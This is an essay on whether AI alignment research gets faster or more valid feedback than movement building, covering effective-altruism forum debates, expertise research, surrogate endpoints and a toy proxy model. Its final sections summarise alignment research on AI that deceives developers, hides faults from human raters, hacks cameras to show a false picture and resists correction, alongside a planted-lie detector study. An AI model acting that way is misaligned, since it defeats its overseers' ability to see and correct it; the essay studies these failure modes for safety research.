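# Does alignment research get faster feedback than movement building?

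## The objection, the reply, and what counts as feedback

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Part of it is alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Another part concerns laws and company policies. People who want to help can do alignment research themselves, or they can do movement building, which means bringing in other people, money and public support to expand that research. The feedback-loop objection is that movement building deserves less effort than research because recruiters and organisers learn too little, too late, about whether their work helps.

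Movement building is work that brings people, money or public support to AI safety through recruitment, training, events and outreach. Practitioners also call it field-building or capacity-building. Object-level research is work on the problem itself, and its branches differ a lot in how quickly anyone can check their results. Conceptual research uses argument, definition and proof, with few or no experiments. Empirical safety research uses experiments on existing AI models to make those models, or later ones, safer. Governance research is about which laws, company policies and agreements should constrain AI.

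The disagreement affects where money and careers go. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the largest funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2026 a member of that team argued that many of the marginal hires at technical and policy organisations could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would have more impact if they did. If the feedback-loop objection is right, that advice sends able people into work where they will struggle to notice their own mistakes.

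### A lie detector and a fellowship

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a detector can tell when a language model is lying. She instructs the model to answer half of a set of questions falsely, records the numerical activity inside the network during each answer, and trains a simple classifier to separate the false answers from the true ones. Then she tests the classifier on new answers. Because she arranged the lies herself, she knows which answers are false and can measure the classifier's accuracy by the evening. Her study is a planted-answer test, an experiment in which researchers build in a fact, such as a lie or a hidden goal, to check whether a method finds it.

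Suppose an organiser runs a ten-week fellowship at a university. Twenty students read about the risks from AI, meet every week to argue about the reading, and talk with working researchers. By the last session the organiser knows how many students stayed and what they thought of the course. She will wait a year or more to find out whether any of them takes a job in AI safety, and she may never find out whether those who did would have taken the job anyway. What would have happened without the work is called the counterfactual.

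The researcher's goal is to lower the risk from AI, and her accuracy figure for lies told on her instructions doesn't directly measure that. Her advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears from this comparison.

### How the objection arose

The objection grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. They called work on growing the movement "meta" and work on the causes themselves "object-level". Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, warned that meta work could crowd out object-level work. Peter Wildeford, who then wrote as Peter Hurford, accepted the usual case for recruiting, that one recruiter can bring in several people who each do as much good as the recruiter would have done. But he worried about the steps between the recruiting and the good it was meant to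 do. He described a plan, a version of which he had funded, to pay someone to find volunteer mentors for new student chapters. The chapters would recruit students, who would graduate and donate to effective charities. That put the salary five steps away from anyone whose life it might improve. The mentors might give worse advice than the paid staff member would have, the chapters might never start, or the students might not donate.

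A plan that will probably achieve nothing can still have a high expected value, so Wildeford did not conclude that such plans were bad. He asked for more scrutiny the further a plan was from its result, and for more people to keep a substantial stake in direct work. He was splitting his own donations evenly. He also feared a movement that recruits people only to recruit more people, which he compared to a college club whose every meeting is about advertising the club.

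A year later, Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, focused on measurement rather than the fear of a self-perpetuating club. Rohin Shah was a movement builder at the time. He ran a local effective altruism group and helped to coordinate others, and he thought most movement-building organisations should get more money. He pointed out that a chain of steps usually comes with a chain of metrics. A central team might count large local groups, each local group might count the people who pledge to donate, and the pledge organisation might count the money pledged. Each of these metrics can mislead. A group can look large by listing vaguely interested students as members. It can use free food and social pressure to collect pledges from students who soon drop out. If each organisation in the chain also overrates its own effect, the one at the top will overrate its final effect many times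 over.

Shah's other point was that counterfactuals are harder to assess in movement building. Effective altruism might have spread by word of mouth without any organisation to promote it. The pledge organisation asked its members what they would have donated otherwise, but their answers may be biased. (Several organisations could also claim credit for the same recruit.) Counterfactuals are now hard to assess in AI safety too. 80,000 Hours attribute part of the field's growth to the surge of interest in AI that followed advanced language models, but doubt that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. Both causes acted over the same years, so we cannot tell from the growth figures alone how much each contributed.

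The claim that research gets better feedback, which neither man had yet made, came from a commenter under Shah's post on 21 December 2016. The commenter tentatively proposed a further trap, that a community might learn more over time by doing object-level work. The first of several possible reasons was that such work "might have better feedback loops". The commenter asked whether effective altruists in ten years would rather have people with a decade of movement building behind them, or a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. Another reader agreed and compared the movement to a company that hires heavily before it has settled on a business model.

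The next day, a different commenter made the charge much more firmly. They wrote that small, informal acts of promotion, such as persuading an aunt to give to a better charity, are easy and sometimes very valuable. But they argued that these opportunities run out fast and that the remaining ones have slower and more ambiguous feedback, so people don't notice when they should stop. They considered full-time movement building the hardest work of all, "because of poor feedback loops", and the easiest in which to do harm.

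*Meta-EA Needs Models* traced the difficulty to movement building's unclear goals. It granted that AI safety also has few concrete answers, but argued that the field's large question can be broken into smaller ones whose answers would help with the large one. Movement building had no such breakdown, the essay argued, because it was unclear whom the work was for and what end it served. If that is right, better data collection would not be enough, because an organiser who has not decided what a fellowship is for cannot say which results would count as failure.

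### The reply

These early arguments took most of their examples from charity fundraising, which they often compared with distributing bed nets against malaria. Shah remarked that randomised trials remove the counterfactual problem for such causes, at least in theory. Nobody can run a randomised trial on whether the world avoids an AI catastrophe, so critics who apply the objection to AI safety lose the comparison that made it look strong.

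Shah conceded that causes concerned with the far future share the counterfactual problem, since nobody knows whether a given catastrophe would have happened, or whether someone else would have prevented it. He thought people in those fields were at least tackling the problem, for instance by looking for risks that few others worked on. A commenter replied within hours that this was too generous. A risk that few people work on now may attract many later, so choosing a neglected risk does not guarantee that one's own work makes the difference. The commenter called work on existential risk "quite analogous" to movement building in this respect. The commenter also noted that organisations working on existential risk plausibly owe much of their effect to drawing in other valuable people, which makes the two kinds of work harder to separate.

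A later forum discussion took the reply further. One participant worried that demanding short feedback loops would rule out all work against existential catastrophe, because the only direct way to judge such work is to observe how far it reduces the number of catastrophes, and nobody would survive the first one to do so. Another participant answered that it depends on how strict the standard of evidence is. Probably no work on existential risk meets a very strict standard. Policy work and technical safety research can meet a medium standard if they prove useful right away on ordinary problems. Most current work meets a weak standard, with exceptions such as speculative research without clear goals or private research that funders must take on trust. This answer weakens both the objection and the simple form of the reply, because it places some research well above other research.

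In a forum post, Milan Griffes accused the effective altruism and Bay Area rationality communities of deciding that they could do enormous good without "tight feedback loops with reality". His list of institutions included funders of research as well as organisations that recruit and train, and he said he had helped spread the mistake himself. The post is weak evidence because Griffes asked readers to work through a list of other essays before responding and did not explain how each one supported his claim. Readers objected to this and voted the post down heavily. In November 2022 he added that he still held the basic point but regretted some of the presentation.

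Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, contradicted the objection most directly when he wrote in 2026 that capacity-building often has "shorter feedback loops than other types of work". He offered no measurements. He was endorsing a colleague's case for capacity-building, and he mentioned the shorter feedback loops, alongside more social contact, as a reason people find the work rewarding. His remark is an informed person's account of what the work is like from day to day. An organiser can see the same evening whether a workshop went well, while someone who writes on AI treaties may wait months for a considered response.

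### Task, field and outcome

Levin and the 2016 commenter can both be right, because "feedback" covers signals at three levels. Task signals show whether the work did what the person intended. Field signals show whether other people in AI safety accept or use the work. Outcome signals show whether the risk of catastrophe fell, which is the ground truth for judging any work in AI safety. For the two imagined cases, the levels look roughly like this.

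| Level | Lie detector | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Accuracy on planted lies, within hours or days | Attendance and understanding of the material, within weeks |
| Field | Reviews, replications, use by an AI developer, over months or years | Research groups hire the fellows and value their work, over months or years |
| Outcome | Whether the detector exposed a deception that would otherwise have led to disaster, at no known date | Whether the fellows' later work lowered the risk, at no known date |

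The two people differ less in the task and field rows than the objection implies. Both get an early signal about the task, then wait for colleagues to judge their work. The researcher's first signal is sharper because she knows the right answer to every question she put to the detector. In the bottom row, neither has a date by which they can expect to know whether their work helped. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, the detector may have helped, another safeguard may have prevented it, or the danger may never have been as great as people feared.

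Signals from the field, such as a hiring decision or a good review, need careful interpretation because they come from people who mostly share the same assumptions about where the danger lies and can be wrong together. Griffes faced disapproval instead. When a critic cited the downvotes as evidence that his approach was ineffective, he replied that the two of them used very different metrics. He may only have been refusing to listen, but anyone who believes that a whole community is mistaken has to discount its approval to some extent, and then has little other feedback.

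### Delay and validity

People in both kinds of work can't observe the outcome directly, so they rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the ground truth, such as a detector's accuracy or a count of career changes. Two properties of a proxy matter. One is delay, the time between an action and the signal about it, which is all that "short feedback loop" refers to. The other is validity, which is how closely the proxy tracks the ground truth.

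Fast feedback is of little use when its validity is low. The lie detector may have learned to recognise the internal traces of an instruction to lie. It would then score very well on the researcher's test but miss a model that deceives its users without being instructed to. She could spend a year raising the test score without making progress on the danger that worried her. The organiser runs the same risk if free food is what fills the room. In both cases the quick signal may do harm because it promptly rewards the wrong changes, whereas someone with no signal would at least know to be cautious. A slower proxy can be better. For example, what a fellow has produced five years after the course is more informative than the form he filled in on the last day.

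Separating these two properties makes most of the history above easier to understand. Levin's remark is about delay. Shah's points about inflated group sizes, fragile pledges and counterfactuals are about validity, the last because a count that includes recruits who would have come anyway does not measure the recruiter's effect. The commenter who complained of slower and more ambiguous feedback meant both. Levin and Shah can therefore both be right, because organisers can hear back quickly and still be misled by career counts.

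### Three versions of the objection

In December 2021, Shah criticized his own post on two grounds that also apply to the wider debate. He wrote that he had not shown that any of his traps occurred in practice, and that he should have dropped the label "meta" and asked which properties of a piece of work, such as a long chain of steps, expose it to which trap. The feedback-loop objection also needs to be broken down, because people who use it make at least three different claims.

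The outcome version is the boldest claim. It holds that researchers learn sooner than movement builders whether they lowered the risk. The reply is directed at this version, and the table already gives reason to doubt it. It could still be partly true if some AI failures are early and small enough to learn from, because researchers could then see whether a safeguard works against a real danger before the largest dangers arrive.

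On the proxy version, nobody observes the outcome, but research has better proxies for it. They arrive sooner, track the outcome more closely, or both. The commenter who started the comparison probably meant something like this. The reply hardly addresses it, because two kinds of work can equally lack feedback on the outcome and still differ greatly in how good their proxies are. The answer may also differ between kinds of research. A proof, an experiment on a model and a treaty proposal are checked in quite different ways, and a well-run fellowship might have better proxies than one of them and worse proxies than another.

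The added-steps version is closest to Wildeford's original worry. It doesn't depend on research having any feedback on outcomes. A fellowship lowers the risk mainly through what its fellows go on to do. If they go into research, the organiser faces every doubt about whether that research helps, as well as doubts about whether the fellows learned anything, whether they stayed in the field and whether they needed her to get there. Pointing out that research is uncertain does not answer this version, because that uncertainty applies to the organiser's work too.

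It has limits, though. Researchers have extra steps too, since somebody must read the paper on the lie detector, believe it and build the detector into a system that matters. The number of steps also matters less when the work is spread over many people. Shah noted that an organisation supporting many others is very unlikely to see them all achieve nothing. An organiser with twenty fellows is in a similar position if their careers can fail for different reasons, but in a worse one if she has steered them all into the same mistaken line of research.

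## What theory says about learning from slow or imperfect signals

If an organiser steers twenty fellows into the same mistaken line of research, whether she can find out early depends on what she can learn from her signals. Psychologists have studied which kinds of practice improve judgement, and statisticians have studied when a quick measurement can replace an outcome that takes years to arrive.

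### When practice improves judgement

In 2001, the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. In a kind environment, people get plenty of accurate feedback that connects each outcome to the judgement behind it. In a wicked environment, the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's example was a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for diagnosing typhoid early. The physician felt each patient's tongue and then predicted that the patient would fall ill. He was always right because he didn't wash his hands and carried the infection from bed to bed, so he got regular feedback that wrongly confirmed his skill at diagnosis.

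In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) argued that a learning environment is wicked when the setting where a person learns doesn't match the setting where they apply the lesson. They imagined a personnel manager who hires people by their score on a test. If the test is noisy but new candidates resemble past ones, the environment is still kind, because the errors are random. It becomes wicked if the manager rejects everyone with a low score and so never sees how such people perform. It also becomes wicked if the people hired get excellent mentors, because they will then do well whatever the test measures.

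An organiser who selects fellows is in almost the same position as this manager. She rarely sees what the rejected applicants would have done on her course, and the applicants she accepts get advice, contacts and references that make her choices look good. The researcher with the lie detector also has a mismatch, because she trains it on instructed lies but wants to catch uninstructed ones. Hogarth and colleagues point out that larger samples might not help with a systematic mismatch. A thousand more instructed lies would tell her more precisely how well the detector catches instructed lies, when she wants to know how well it catches uninstructed ones.

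Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. (Validity here describes a whole environment, not a single proxy.) Second, the person must be able to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Poker meets both conditions despite the luck involved, because good bets pay off over many hands. Long-range political forecasting fails the first. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts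 forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task is impossible.

They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experience brings expertise and others in which it doesn't. The first list includes physicists, mathematicians and astronomers, and the second includes personnel selectors, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Much research resembles the first group's work and choosing promising students resembles the second's, which seems to support the feedback-loop objection. But a governance researcher who tries to predict how governments will treat AI in ten years has more in common with an intelligence analyst than with a physicist. Being good at physics is also different from being good at predicting which physics will matter to a distant practical problem.

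Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at some of their tasks and not others, and they consider it the rule. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People find it hard to tell where their own skill ends. Kahneman was particularly interested in finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on short-term tasks but only delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term judgements. Their short-term successes make them confident about both. A researcher who gets an accuracy figure every evening runs the same risk. She may become very good at building lie detectors and feel just as sure, with much less reason, that they are what the world needs.

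Organisers can be overconfident as well. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted performance, but he still felt certain. Someone who interviews fellowship applicants should probably distrust the same feeling.

All this concerns intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning, but people can also reason their way to a conclusion or keep records. Kahneman and Klein describe a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. An organiser with poor intuitions could therefore still improve by writing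 down each applicant's scores and comparing them with the applicants' careers years later. But nobody can measure how much a fellow lowered the risk from AI, so she will have to compare the scores with a measurable proxy.

### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. Trials of cancer treatments take a long time if researchers must wait to see who dies, so they may measure whether tumours shrink instead. A substitute measure like this is called a surrogate endpoint. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the statistician Ross Prentice (1989) required that a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. This was stricter than the standard used by some of his colleagues, who accepted a surrogate if it had a clear enough statistical relationship with the true outcome.

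To make this workable he proposed a condition on rates. Let T be the true outcome, S the history of the surrogate, and x the treatment. Then

rate of T, given S and x = rate of T, given S alone.

In words, once we know the surrogate's value, also knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help us predict the outcome. Any effect of the treatment on the outcome must go through the surrogate. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome.

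A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular comparisons. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, an organiser who counts alumni working in AI safety may be able to use that count to compare two ways of advertising the same course, provided that both attract similar people. The count probably won't work for comparing two reading lists, because the reading may change what alumni work on as well as whether they get jobs. In alignment research, the accuracy of a lie detector might help a researcher compare two classifiers trained on the same data, but mislead her when she compares two ways of producing the lies.

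A hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can break the condition even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogate, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Suppose ambition makes students more likely both to finish a course and to do good research later. If the organiser adds free dinners, more students finish, but the average finisher is now less ambitious. Anyone who assumes the new finishers will do as much good research as the old ones did will overestimate the effect of the dinners. If the dinners also turn the course into a social club and the most ambitious students leave, completions could rise while good research falls. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, although the two usually go together. In medicine, regulators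 relied on a misleading surrogate when they approved drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, mistakenly believing the drugs would also reduce deaths.

Economists have extended the idea to effects that take years to appear. Susan Athey and colleagues combine several short-run measurements into a prediction of the long-run outcome, which they call a surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's assumptions. In the short-run experiment, there must be no hidden differences between people who got the treatment and people who didn't. Prentice's condition must hold. And the relationship between the short-run measurements and the outcome must be the same in the older data as in the new experiment. This last assumption is hard to meet in AI safety, because someone who learned from the fellows of 2018 which early signs predict useful work would be applying the lesson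 to a field with different employers, different AI systems and far more people.

Checking the assumptions is hard even with good data. A 2024 checklist for reporting clinical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) tested several formulations of the criteria on a randomised trial of an Alzheimer's drug, to see whether the drug affected cognitive decline through its effect on amyloid in the brain. The width of the confidence intervals varied by a factor of up to 17 across different reasonable ways of measuring the variables and adjusting for patients' characteristics.

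Online companies have the most practice with short-run proxies, since the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year and few last longer than three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects lessons from 26 specialists at 15 platforms and 4 universities. In their experience, effects seldom change sign between the short run and the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, including content quality. When Facebook stopped limiting clickbait for a random group of users, they were more active a month later but less active two years later. If AI safety resembles these platforms, the organiser should worry most about changes that raise a quickly measured count by lowering quality.

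The comparison has a serious limit, though. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Netflix could check its two-week decisions against two-month results, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes, some averted and some not, to test whether a detector's accuracy or a count of career changes predicts the outcome.

Researchers and organisers can still check the earlier links. An organiser can find out whether performance on the course predicts what fellows are doing five years later, and a researcher can find out whether her detector works on deception she did not instruct the model to produce. Both still need an argument for the last link, that good careers or good detectors lower the risk.

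### Speed against validity

A small model shows how much faster feedback is worth when it comes from a less valid proxy. This matters because critics of movement building often treat fast feedback as an advantage in itself.

Think of each reading of a proxy as the sum of a stable part and noise. The stable part belongs to the project and stays the same from one reading to the next. The noise differs every time and has nothing to do with the project's true value. Let r be the correlation between the stable part and the true value, and let h be the reliability of one reading, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the stable part. If we average n readings, the stable part keeps its variance, h, while the variance of the noise shrinks from 1 − h to (1 − h)/n. The stable part's share of the total variance is then nh/(1 + (n − 1)h), and the average correlates with the true value at

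r × √( nh / (1 + (n − 1)h) ).

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) splits a proxy's quality into the same two parts: how well its real movements match the long-term outcome, and how noisy it is. More readings reduce only the noise. As n grows, the square root approaches 1 and the correlation approaches r, so extra readings can't raise the correlation above r.

A fast proxy might give a reading every fortnight with r = 0.3, and a slow one every six months with r = 0.6. Both have h = 0.2. These values are illustrative, because nobody can measure r against an AI catastrophe.

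A funder might rank many projects by their average reading and keep the top tenth. If the readings and the true values follow a bell curve, the average true value of the chosen projects will exceed that of the whole pool by about 1.75 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between readings and true values. A funder with perfect information would gain about 1.75 standard deviations, and one who chose at random would gain nothing on average.

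| Time elapsed | Fast proxy: readings | Correlation | Gain | Slow proxy: readings | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0 | none | none |
| 3 months | 6 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0 | none | none |
| 6 months | 13 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 1 year | 26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 5 years | 130 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

For the first six months, only the fast proxy is available. At six months, a single slow reading is slightly better than thirteen fast ones. After a year, two slow readings give a correlation of about 0.35, against 0.28 for 26 fast readings. No number of fast readings can match 0.35, because their correlation can never exceed 0.3.

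This result depends on the inputs. If r for the fast proxy were 0.4, the fast proxy would still be ahead after a year. The result also depends on when someone has to decide, because a funder who must renew a grant after three months can't use a signal that arrives after six, however good it is. Fast proxies also need not be much less valid. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports proxies for online experiments that were 6 to 10 times more sensitive than the short-run version of the main metric and rarely moved in the opposite direction to it. The experimenters could check this because they had long-run results to compare with.

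If r is negative, more feedback makes the funder's choices worse. Suppose r is −0.3, so that projects that score well tend to be the worse ones. After one reading, the funder's chosen tenth is worse than a random draw by 0.24 standard deviations. After 26 readings, it is worse by 0.49. Each reading makes the funder more confident in a ranking that tends to put worse projects higher. Similarly, each confirmed diagnosis encouraged the typhoid physician to examine more patients in the same way. A funder who suspects that r is negative should prefer less feedback of this kind, or favor the projects that score badly.

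### What happens when people aim at the proxy

The model treats r as fixed, but using a proxy can change it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people try to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give an example they call metric gaming. A company finds that users who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60 days, so it sends every user a notification on day 7. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the old relationship with day 60 no longer holds because the notification caused the new visits.

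The free food and social pressure that Shah imagined in student groups would work in the same way. Suppose some organisers learn to raise the fast score consistently by methods that have nothing to do with the value of their programmes. If this doubles the stable variation in scores between programmes, r falls from 0.3 to 0.21 in the model. The correlation after 26 readings falls from 0.28 to 0.20, and the gain from choosing the top tenth falls from 0.49 to 0.36 standard deviations. More readings won't remove the error, because it is the same every fortnight. Reliability meanwhile rises from 0.2 to 0.33, so a funder who judged the proxy by the consistency of its readings would think it had improved.

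A fast signal makes this easier, because people who get 26 scores a year have 26 chances to notice what raises the score. The same thing can happen to researchers whenever they tune a method against a fixed test. A team that adjusts its lie detector every evening will eventually find features that occur only in its own set of lies.

### The chain from recruiter to result

Movement builders also face the extra steps that worried Wildeford, and an example with invented numbers shows how those steps can lower the chance of success. Suppose a researcher takes on one project, which has a 20% chance of reducing the risk. An organiser with one fellow needs the fellow to become a researcher because of the course, which might have a 10% chance, and then needs the fellow's project to succeed, which also has a 20% chance. Her overall chance is 2%. Whatever the exact numbers, the organiser's chance with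 one fellow will always be lower than the researcher's, because she has the researcher's uncertainty and some of her own.

Shah answered that an organisation usually supports many people, and they are unlikely to all fail. If twenty fellows each have an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The organiser can expect 0.4 successful projects on average, and the researcher 0.2. Shah's answer works in this case because the cohort is more likely than the researcher to produce something useful, even though each fellow is unlikely to succeed.

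The calculation changes if the projects share a cause of failure. For example, all the fellows might go into the same line of research, which has a 20% chance of being sound and is otherwise worthless. The organiser can still expect 0.4 successes on average, but they all come in the one case in five where the line is sound, so the chance that at least one fellow succeeds falls from 33% to about 18%. Recruiting more fellows into the same line can't raise that chance above 20%, whereas 200 independent fellows would give her a 98% chance of at least one success. As with repeated readings of a poor proxy, averaging removes the errors that differ from fellow to fellow but leaves the error they share.

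Something other than the organiser's own mistake could also cause all her fellows to fail. They may all have learned the same picture of how AI could go wrong from the same few writers, or they may all take jobs at one company that ignores their results. But if the whole field shares the mistake, the researcher is probably making it too. In the example above, the organiser's chance of any success is then 18% and the researcher's is 20%, a small difference, and the organiser still has the higher average. Because failures can share a cause, having many fellows doesn't make movement building safe, but this alone doesn't show that research is the better choice.

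The chain also limits how much the organiser can learn. Suppose that scores at the end of a course correlate 0.5 with whether the course produced an additional researcher, and that producing one correlates 0.3 with lowering the risk. If the scores are related to the risk only through the careers, the two correlations multiply, and the scores correlate only 0.15 with lowering the risk. The delays also add up, because she has to wait for the careers to begin and then for the research.

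Even so, a weak signal can be worth having if the options differ a lot in value. The table measures gains in standard deviations of the options' value. If fellowships vary twice as much in value as research projects do, a funder gains as much from a signal with a correlation of 0.15 when choosing fellowships as from one with a correlation of 0.3 when choosing research projects.

### When the unknown value of research cancels

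The strongest reply to the chain argument is that an organiser may not need to know how valuable the research is. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has set out the multiplier argument, which says that you nearly double your lifetime impact if you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career, rather than spending that time on direct work yourself. Bergal calls this the naive case and notes that it depends on how good your own work would have been and on how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are.

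Let v be the unknown value of a full career in the recruiter's own line of research. She spends a fraction f of her career on recruiting and brings in m additional people, each of whom does work q times as good as hers. Her total is

v × (1 − f + mq),

compared with v if she only does research. As long as v is positive, recruiting is better whenever mq is greater than f, and v has dropped out. If she gives up a tenth of her career and brings in one equal, she achieves 1.9 times as much as she would have alone. If she gives up all of it, she needs the equivalent of slightly more than one recruit as good as she is.

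This is a good answer to part of the objection. All the doubts about whether alignment research helps apply both to the organiser's recruiting and to the research she would otherwise have done, so they cannot count against recruiting in that comparison. Movement building adds further uncertainty, but she can learn about that by following people's careers, without waiting to see whether the world avoids a catastrophe.

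Learning m and q is still hard. Only recruits who would not have come anyway count towards m, and several organisations may count the same one. In an example of Shah's, five organisations each spend $1,000 on Alice, who then does $2,000 worth of good. If she would have done nothing had any of the five not paid, each can honestly claim to have doubled its money, although together they spent $5,000 to get $2,000. Recruits also start late. If a recruit needs two years of training, and work on AI safety can make a difference for only ten more years, she contributes 80% as much as someone who starts at once, or a third as much if only three years remain.

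To estimate q, an organiser can compare her fellows with herself by signs such as who gets hired and whose papers people use. If those signs are misleading in the same way for everyone, the error may partly cancel too. But selection can make the error larger for the fellows. A programme that admits people because they look employable will produce fellows who do better on these signs than in their actual work, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

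The cancellation fails when recruits do different work from the recruiter's. Suppose she is an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside AI models, and her recruits mostly go into policy. We have to compare m times the value of a policy career with v, so we need to know the ratio of a policy career's value to v. With three recruits and a ratio of 2, a full-time organiser achieves six times what she would have achieved as a researcher. With a ratio of 0.2, she achieves 0.6 times as much and should have stayed in research. Some uncertainty still cancels, since both kinds of work are worth little if the danger was never real. But the organiser has to judge which kind of work is better, and she can't learn that from hiring figures or participants' satisfaction. The multiplier argument is therefore strongest for a researcher who trains people to do what she does, and weaker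 for an organiser who introduces students to the whole field and lets them choose.

It also fails when the work may do harm, because dividing both sides of the comparison by v preserves its direction only if v is positive. If v is negative, three recruits do three times as much damage as one, and a very successful organiser does more harm than an unsuccessful one. Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do harm, though she expects most efforts by thoughtful and well-informed people to be very positive.

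Suppose a line of research has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good a year and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. Over ten years, a researcher who never finds out which it is can expect to do 2 units of good, while one who finds out after a year, and stops if the work is harmful, can expect to do 5.6 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1). If recruits would also find out and stop, v cancels as before, and a full-time organiser needs the equivalent of just over one recruit. But if the organiser would have noticed the harm and her recruits would carry on regardless, because they trust her judgement or need the salary, each recruit can expect to do only 2 units of good, and she needs nearly three of them to match the research she could have done herself.

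## Argument, proof and peer judgement as checks on conceptual research

How soon a researcher can discover that her line of work is mistaken depends on what she can check it against. The researcher with the lie detector gets an accuracy figure every evening. Someone who works on alignment by argument and proof may hear colleagues' objections the same afternoon, but signs that the whole approach was misconceived come much more slowly.

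### Why some researchers work without experiments

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on the cases where this doesn't work. He reasoned that we will probably survive if people can see the problems with their AI systems and keep fixing them, so AI kills us mostly in worlds where trial and error has failed.

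Two well-known reasons are that AI might become much more capable very suddenly, so that developers get no second attempt, and that it might behave well in order to deceive them. John Wentworth thinks some duller failures are more robust. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks the common practice of training AI on human ratings of its behaviour has the same effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and makes the rest harder to find.

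People can also fail to look for the right thing. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, tests it, and publishes the plans. The generator passes every test, but nobody has asked whether the design could be turned into a bomb. His historical case is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory trial could not have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to appear.

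Readers objected that this reasoning may make conceptual research look hopeless too. If researchers in such a world get no feedback when they are wrong, they have no obvious way to separate good arguments from bad ones, and they might do better to bet on the worlds where experiments help. Suppose, for example, that the two kinds of world are equally likely, and that we have a 90% chance of surviving the kind where trial and error works and a 5% chance of surviving the other. The second kind has far more room for improvement, but if a year of experiments raises the 90% to 91%, and a year of conceptual work raises the 5% to only 5.1%, the experiments do ten times as much good. Wentworth's argument is about where the room for improvement lies, and it supports conceptual research only if people can also make progress there by thinking.

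### Proposing and breaking

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a way of making such progress in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted a training method that would never produce an "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between thinking of a method and thinking of a plausible story in which it fails. One story is enough to rule a method out, however unlikely, provided it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. A method also fails if it makes the AI much less useful than its competitors, since developers would not adopt it.

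He gave three rounds as examples. In the first, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best-rated video. This could fail if the AI finds a way to hack the cameras to show a pleasant fiction, and people can't detect the hack from the video. A natural repair is to give the people AI assistants that point out consequences they would have missed.

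The second story describes a problem with that repair. The AI may have learned its model of the world from a huge number of videos, through a process too large to divide into pieces that assistants could check. If the developers refuse to use the model, their AI is uncompetitive, but if they use it, they face the problem of the hacked cameras again. Christiano therefore turned to methods that search only for models a person can understand.

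As an objection to these proposals, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms and has no need for concepts such as "person" or "camera". The story failed because the AI's computer is itself part of the world and can't run a complete simulation of its own atoms. He then found that a less extreme version raised the same problem, because an AI could reason with simple concepts that are alien to us without simulating every atom. He tests objections the same way he tests proposals, by filling in details until a story either contradicts itself or begins to look like something that could happen.

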